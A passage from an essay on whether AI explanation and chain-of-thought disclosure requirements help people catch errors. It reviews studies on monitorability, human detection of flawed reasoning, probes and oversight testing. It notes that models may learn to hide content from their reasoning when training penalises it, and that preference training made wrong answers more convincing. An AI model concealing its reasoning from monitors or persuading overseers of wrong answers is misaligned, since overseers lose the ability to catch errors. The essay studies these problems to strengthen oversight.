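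Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over the contents of its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Lower perplexity is one of developers' goals, so they are unlikely to avoid the problem unless they try to.

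A law that required developers to disclose a model's written reasoning could achieve less each year, even if they complied fully, because the text might record a shrinking share of the model's actual reasoning.

### How people read flawed reasoning

Reasoning can also be readable and complete without helping anyone notice a mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's judgement and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

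| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people still reported an error. A missing step raised that rate by only about 24 points, while the other flaws raised it by more than 50. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they have to know what should be there to notice a missing step. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced without any tampering. AI models checking for the same flaws also overlooked missing steps most often, so replacing the human reader with an AI monitor may not solve this problem.

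People were less likely to report errors when the wording was confident than when it was neutral. Confident wording multiplied the odds of reporting by about 0.61 (*e*^−0.49), so if half of readers would report a flaw under neutral wording, about 38% would report it under confident wording. People's agreement and trust hardly changed.

The hint tests and this experiment both suggest that readers can struggle to notice what written reasoning leaves out. An omitted influence is even harder to see than a missing step, because the remaining argument may be complete. Moral questions are a demanding test, though, since readers can't look up the right answer, and people may do better with facts or code.

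In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning about arithmetic, facts and logic in six formats. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better in a plain chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong, and they had high trust and little willingness to check.

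Evidence that readers can inspect may be more useful than reasoning. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and could either use the verdict or ask for more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants rated the documents as the most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong, whether it was confident or unsure, and whether or not they saw an explanation.

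Participants used the documents less when they had an explanation, returning to them mainly when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Those who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. An explanation can therefore replace the evidence it describes, and this is most likely among people who already trust the system.

Providing links doesn't ensure that people check them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants overrelied less on the AI when sources were listed, although they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The experimenters had chosen reliable sources, so the links may have helped by looking credible. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this and related work and conclude that sources make checking easier, whereas explanations alone can increase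 reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Lack and colleagues theorise that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human thought and so make a system seem capable of judgement. People then defer to its written reasoning if they also believe it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all.

This argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, and Lack and colleagues acknowledge that chains of thought don't necessarily increase deference. Their proposal would also lose some benefits, such as the accuracy that radiologists in Spitzer's study gained from step-by-step reasoning. A narrower rule would let systems show reasoning but not present it as an account of what caused the answer.

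### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Justified or Just Convincing?* by proposing a measure of error verifiability, the degree to which a justification lets a reader tell whether an answer is right. They first record whether a reader judges the answer correctly without the justification, which divides the cases into four groups. The score is the average success rate across the groups once readers see the justification. The rates below are invented.

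| Answer | Reader's verdict without the justification | Correct verdicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 40% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 70% |
| Right | Rejected | 80% |
| Right | Accepted | 95% |

The score here is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 4, or about 0.71. A reader who accepted everything would get 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A useless justification therefore can't score well just because the model is accurate, as is also the case with separate rates for right and wrong advice.

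In a small test, 19 students judged answers to problems from school mathematics competitions. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that the justifications added little for people who could solve the problems themselves.

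Zhu and colleagues used AI models as readers for their larger comparisons, after finding that the models' verdicts agreed moderately with the students'. Further training raised one model's accuracy on school arithmetic by up to 56 points but barely changed error verifiability. One stage, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, seemed to make wrong answers more convincing. Among wrong answers that the AI readers would have accepted without a justification, the share they recognised as wrong when given one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

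Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because readers had more trouble with their wrong answers. Better models may write more persuasive justifications. Or they may make mistakes only on the hardest questions, where any error is difficult to see, and the four groups adjust for difficulty only roughly. Either way, the errors that remain are harder for an overseer to catch.

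The two methods that worked both brought in other information. For mathematics, a program compared the answer with other attempts at the same question and flagged inconsistencies. For factual questions, it used the results of an outside fact-check. Changing the style or stating confidence more accurately did not solve the problem.

### When the system outperforms its overseers

The findings from medicine and lending raise a concern about more capable systems. If expertise protects people from bad advice, overseers would lose that protection when a system knows more than any of them. They would be like the laypeople who judged moles, for whom written explanations made wrong advice more harmful.

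The first premise is only partly true, since the medical studies gave little evidence that experts use explanations to tell right advice from wrong. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators screened proposals for a social innovation competition. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding written explanations made them follow the AI more without improving their decisions, and they rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. So explanations already give weak protection in some fields where people know as much as the system.

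People may still be able to check the written reasoning of a system that outperforms them. A reader can notice that step 4 contradicts step 2 without knowing more than the author. Expertise matters most for noticing omissions, since the reader has to supply what the text lacks. If this is right, overseers of a superior system will stop being able to notice missing considerations well before they stop being able to notice contradictions.

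Zhu and colleagues' tests with AI readers provide some evidence that written justifications can help weaker readers. When these readers had to answer at once, without working through the problem, they judged 55.0% of answers correctly without a justification and 84.8% with one. About half of the answers were wrong, so accepting every answer would not have produced this gain. But the researchers had selected the questions so that such readers would misjudge about half of them unaided, which probably exaggerates the improvement. School competition problems are also easier to check than, say, a plan for a new drug.

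The inference therefore fails as a general rule, but it holds wherever checking an answer takes as much knowledge as producing it. The two remaining ways to help overseers are to make more answers checkable and to find evidence that doesn't come from the model's own words.

### Answers that people can check without expertise

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of answers that can be very hard to find but easy to check. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes each step in a form that a small program can check against fixed logical rules. The program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs that settled problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote such a proof, or know how it found the idea, because the program checks the proof itself.

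People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets customers withdraw more than their balance, but the statement covers only withdrawals in whole euros. The checker could accept a valid proof even though the software lets someone overdraw by 50 cents. The expert now has to read one statement carefully instead of following thousands of steps.

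Other kinds of answer allow weaker checks.

| What the system provides | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Run a proof checker | A statement that doesn't match the real question |
| A computer program | Run tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| A claim about a document | Read the cited passage | Other documents that contradict it |
| A forecast | Usually none until the event | Most possible errors |

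Many decisions in credit, criminal justice and medicine involve forecasts, so the success of machine-checked proofs has little bearing on them. That success is more relevant to advanced AI that writes software or does mathematical research, where developers could ask for a checkable result from the start.

Developers can also train models to write reasoning that others can check. In a prover–verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) judges them. Training rewards the prover for convincing the verifier, in some rounds with correct solutions and in others with wrong ones, while the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kirchner and colleagues in which reasoning trained this way was also clearer to human readers. But the method needs problems with known answers, so it is easier to apply to school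 mathematics than to open questions.

A newer approach doesn't need known answers. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the reasoning

Suppose an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict which it is with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits of information. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three.

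This is promising for people who watch for dangerous behaviour, and it shows that developers can work against the trend. It is less useful to someone checking an answer, because reasoning that consisted only of "I will choose option B" would predict the output perfectly without helping the reader decide whether B is right.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research looks for evidence in a model's internal activity instead of its text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that developers urgently need such methods to find faults in advanced systems. One simple technique is a probe. Researchers collect many answers that they know to be right or wrong, record the numbers inside the model as it produces each one, and fit a weighted sum that predicts which answers are right. They can then apply the sum to new answers:

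score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here each *h* is one of the model's internal numbers, and the weights *w* and constant *b* come from the examples. Young cites research on whether models hold information about an answer's correctness that they leave out of their chain of thought. If they do, an overseer could use a probe to spot an answer that may be wrong even though its written reasoning looks flawless.

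A probe learns a correlation, so it may fail on questions unlike its examples. Someone also has to know the right answers to those examples, which is a serious limit for systems that work on problems nobody has solved. A high score for "probably wrong" also doesn't show the overseer where the mistake is. But a probe and a chain of thought are likely to fail in different ways, so a conflict between them is a good reason to investigate.

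### What a duty could demand, and of whom

A useful duty would start with developers, because only they have the raw reasoning and access to the model's internals. Davies and Bearman recommend that they report on five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chains of thought and examine the relevant parts of the model's design
- how easily a person can follow the text
- how the model scores on tests of faithfulness
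- what share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses
- how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the actions

Comparing a monitor's results with and without the written reasoning prevents a misleading claim of success. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful behaviour with the reasoning and 88% without it, the reasoning adds only 2 percentage points, however readable it is. It would also help to know how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on all leading developers to publish this alongside their perplexity figures, as OpenAI has done.

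Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none reported all five items, but each item was reported by at least one company, so reporting the full set is feasible. Disclosure alone may not be enough, though. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and released it anyway. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, takes the stronger position that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

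Developers have good reasons not to publish raw reasoning. Rivals could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Giving access only to regulators or approved evaluators avoids most of this risk. Ordinary users would lose little, since they would struggle to judge thousands of words of raw text and are more likely to benefit from evidence.

| Who owes it | To whom | What they should provide |
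|---|---|---|
| Developer | Regulator or approved evaluator | Raw reasoning, relevant design details, access for tests |
| Developer | Organisation using the system | Whether the displayed text is raw or a summary, and how well it helps people recognise wrong answers |
| Organisation using the system | Its staff | Source passages, calculations or test results they can check |
| Organisation using the system | Affected person | The data and rules behind the decision, with reasons it has tested |

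A badly designed explanation requirement could make a model's reasoning harder to check. Davies and Bearman warn that if training penalises certain content in the chain of thought, a model may learn to hide that content without changing its behaviour. A regulator that fined companies for alarming sentences in raw reasoning would give them a motive to train models not to write such sentences. It would do better to penalise harmful behaviour and protect developers who hand over unflattering text.

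Organisations that make decisions about people should not be able to meet explanation requirements by passing on whatever reason the model writes. The bank in the earlier example could test its model's stated reason, high debts, by rerunning the application with lower debts and then with a different address. If only the change of address leads to approval, the bank has found the reason it must give the applicant, and that reason may be unlawful.

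## Whether other requirements catch more errors

Many critics of explanation requirements would prefer that the law require tests rather than explanations. For example, a bank could rerun an application with a different address to see whether its model's decision changes. Other critics would change how users receive an AI system's advice or require a person to review it. These alternatives catch different errors at different times.

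| Requirement | Errors it can catch | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the user | Wrong outputs the user can recognise | Before the decision | Reading time, possibly more trust in wrong advice |
| Explanation for the affected person | Wrong data, unfair rules | After the decision | The person's own effort |
| Validation | Faults common enough to show up in test cases | Before anyone uses the system | Collecting cases with known answers |
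| Monitoring | Faults that appear or grow during use | After some people have suffered harm | Tracking outcomes |
| Designs that make users think first | Wrong outputs the user could have noticed alone | Before the decision | Time and annoyance |
| Human review of every output | The same, if the reviewer really checks | Before the decision | Staff, false reassurance |

### Validation and monitoring

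Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They can rely on such drugs because experience and trials show that they help. By the same reasoning, a hospital should ask whether a diagnostic system is accurate rather than whether anyone can explain it.

In medicine, too, good explanations have turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease more often than the comparison group.

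People who favour testing can also answer the asthma example by proposing that regulators approve each system only for the decisions on which developers have tested it, as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Hospitals then would not be allowed to use a model that predicts deaths under normal care to decide who goes home. But someone still has to notice that predicting those deaths and deciding who can go home are different questions, and the doctors noticed because they could read the rule.

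The comparison with drugs is weaker for rare cases. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 2,000 patients, and the model misses a condition that 20 of them have. Its accuracy falls by only one percentage point. If the condition affects one patient in 2,000, the test has a 37% chance of including nobody with it.

A system can also do well on average but badly where doctors most need help. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of 6,928 patients and gave more weight to those whose doctors had happened to do what the model would have recommended. Overall, the model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. This advantage disappeared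 among patients with abnormal results in many parts of the body, for whom the model may even have done worse than the doctors. Grouping patients by severity of illness did not reveal this weakness, so a tester had to choose the right groups to find it.

Monitoring can catch faults that validation misses, including those that appear when the patients or equipment change, but only after they have caused errors. Suppose a hospital checks 50 of a model's diagnoses a week and usually finds that 5% are wrong. Then a new scanner doubles the error rate. In the first week the hospital would expect five errors instead of two or three, which could easily be chance. After four weeks it would expect 20 instead of 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. By then the scanner has caused about ten extra wrong diagnoses among the checked cases alone. A lender would need much longer to detect a similar fault,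 because loans take months or years to go bad.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Some researchers would keep explanations but change when people see them. They borrow a method from hospitals, which use checklists and deliberate pauses to prevent hasty diagnoses. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar taste. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the same material.

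| What people saw | Right ingredient picked when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient picked overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Advice and explanation, with forced thinking | 27% | 57% |

Forced thinking more than tripled people's success rate when the AI's advice was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that people with forced thinking did about 5 points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%), which cancelled out most of the gain. If those differences held for a model that was right 90% of the time, forced thinking would lower overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A regulator would have to decide whether a more effective human check was worth that loss.

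Everyone who saw the AI's advice also received an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether forcing people to think works better than leaving explanations out.

People liked the most effective designs least and found them more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose software by staff preference could therefore end up with the version that catches the fewest errors. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such designs better than consumers, who usually abandon them.

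Forced thinking helped people notice the AI's mistakes whether or not they enjoyed difficult thinking. But only those who enjoyed it became clearly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments on partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest as they looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more. A complete solution to either task is fairly easy to check, like the highlighted routes in the maze studies, so withholding part of it may just make checking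 harder.

A warning is cheaper than either approach. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias in a medical setting. But the warnings modelled on *Loomis* did not improve bail decisions, so a regulator can't assume a warning that works in one setting will work in another.

### Showing how likely the advice is to be wrong

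A confidence signal shows users which advice to check rather than explaining the advice. In Buçinca's experiment, adding the AI's confidence to an explanation made no clear difference. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to make decisions about meals for people with diabetes. Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then received one of six kinds of further help. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it 46% of the time. Showing confidence levels did improve accuracy here, while asking reflective questions did not clearly help. Only 18 participants received each kind of help, so the comparison between the six kinds is weak.

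A model's confidence can also be wrong, so another option is to consult other models. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of flawed advice, tested this in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians. The physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without an accuracy figure and a traffic-light signal drawn from three other models.

To see how such a signal could help, suppose a model gets 10 of 100 diagnoses wrong, and a light is green when the other models agree with its diagnosis.

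| Signal | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Amber or red | 10 | 6 | 38% |

A doctor who carefully checks only the 16 amber and red cases could find six of the ten errors. All the models make the other four errors, and the green light makes these harder to catch. In the used-car experiment, people similarly overrode wrong advice less often when two assessments agreed. A test of a traffic light should therefore report errors under green lights separately.

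### Leaving the reasoning to the doctor

An AI system could also give less direct advice, so that doctors have to reach their own conclusions. Sivaraman's team tested this with 228 American critical care physicians, using six complex sepsis cases. For each case, the physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI showed some physicians one recommended treatment, some two or three options to consider, and others one to three options to avoid. Everyone also decided one case without AI. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

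| Form of advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best when the AI gave a single recommendation, and they did significantly better with that than with options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less direct forms to protect physicians from bad advice. None of the three forms was clearly better than no AI, so the result is not strong evidence for using the system.

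Physicians who saw a recommendation often changed it instead of accepting or rejecting it. They might keep the suggested amount of fluid, for example, but use a different number of drugs. When the advice was poor, treatments close to the recommended one were much more likely to be among the best than treatments further from it. One physician reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

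Physicians also over-relied on the advice. Those who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who didn't, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Options to consider may have taken more effort to understand, and several physicians disliked conflicting suggestions.

This complicates the argument for forced thinking, because a design that seems to leave more room for judgement can leave people with less attention for the case. It also shows that testing a model alone is not enough, since anyone who knew only that the recommendations were right 31.8% of the time would have expected them to make these decisions worse.

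### Relying on a human in the loop

Many laws simply require a person to oversee the system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and guidance documents of this kind. The argument runs:

1. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do.
2. Oversight rules then ask the same staff to recognise when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.
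3. Most evidence suggests that they cannot do this reliably, even with explanations or training.
4. The rules nevertheless reassure the public, so governments adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the end of the process.

Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false match by facial recognition software. The technology companies blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

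In *Loomis*, the court accepted the risk scores because the defendant's sentence would have been the same without them, but Green points out that a score can improve decisions only if it changes some of them.

The third step is too broad. The judge in Dane County did better than the risk assessment would have alone, and the sepsis physicians did much better than the recommendations they received. But a government can't know in advance whether its staff will do as well, which supports Green's proposal. Under it, agencies would have to show that a tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it, first in experiments with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use it. The public or an elected body would review this evidence before approving the tool, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it. None of the policies Green examined required such experiments.

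Financial regulators raised similar doubts in 2026, mainly because of AI agents that can trade or make payments by themselves. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, thought keeping overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. Seers (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said in June that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

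Simple arithmetic supports Breeden. If agents make 10,000 payments a day and a person needs one minute to review each, the bank needs about 21 people reviewing payments for eight hours a day. If it instead reviews a random 2%, and ten payments a day are wrong, it will catch one error every five days on average. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the limits of human review at this scale shaped the board's advice on oversight. That advice appeared in a June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

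Explanations face a similar problem. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), several industry participants said that the traditional way of validating a model, which emphasises understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. These firms would benefit from lighter rules, so their view should be treated with some caution. But Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also put testing first in September, according to Harding's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026).

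### A test with planted errors

The law could require evidence that people catch errors instead of requiring a feature that is supposed to help them do so. Such a duty could work like this:

1. The tester collects past cases with known answers, including many that the system got wrong.
2. Ordinary users judge a mixture of right and wrong advice without knowing which is which.
3. Half of them, chosen at random, also see the explanation.
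4. The company publishes how often each group followed right advice and how often it followed wrong advice.

Suppose the published results were as follows.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 85% | 60% |
| With the explanation | 88% | 50% |

Users caught 40% of the errors without the explanation and 50% with it. To confirm a difference of this size, the tester needs enough wrong advice in each group:

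*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of errors caught. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

Each of the two groups therefore has to make 385 judgements on planted errors, for a total of 770. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many.

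This assumes that every judgement is independent, but careful doctors will catch more errors than careless ones. If each user judges *m* errors, and *ρ* measures how alike one user's judgements are, the tester must multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. When planning the sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues allowed for values of *ρ* from 0.1 to 0.4. For that range, a test with ten errors per user would need 74 to 178 users in each group. The errors should also vary, because a test that repeats the same ten shows only how people handle those ten.

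The sepsis experiment also suggests that the tester should record the quality of the final decision, because a physician who improves a bad recommendation has neither followed nor ignored it.

A partial precedent already exists. QA Financial's *How regulators are testing their way into AI governance* reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tests whole AI systems, including the role of the people who oversee them, not just the models. A duty to publish both reliance rates would go further by letting hospitals and banks compare products.

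### Objections to testing the human check

Testing professionals is expensive. If one in ten pieces of advice is wrong, each user must judge 100 cases to see ten errors. At the sepsis physicians' typical pace of 106 seconds per case, that takes almost three hours. Sivaraman's team offered $75 for a study that typically took 18 minutes, or about $250 an hour. At that rate, payments to users alone would total roughly $110,000 to $260,000. A large developer could afford this but a small clinic could not, so the duty should fall on whoever sells the system. If a quarter of the advice were wrong, the test would cost 60% less, but users who see so many errors will probably be more alert than they are at work.

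Planting errors during real work would give a more realistic result, but a doctor might act on one. The software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone treated the patient, and staff might come to assume that any strange advice was part of a test.

Companies could also game the test by planting obvious errors, recruiting their most careful users or designing explanations around the mistakes they expect. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the errors itself from the system's real records, keeping them secret and selecting users at random. The test would still cover only known kinds of mistakes. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as an error in bail or lending, because a sensible prediction can turn out wrong.

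A good result would not settle whether an organisation should use the system at all. Green argues that better oversight could even make an unjust use harder to oppose, because critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance as well as to the mistakes.

Testing also would not give affected people the information they need to challenge a decision, which an explanation can. Ana's bank could publish excellent reliance rates while her credit file still contained someone else's unpaid card, and a test of loan officers would not reveal that entry to her. An applicant refused for having recently arrived in the country would still need to know the rule to challenge it.
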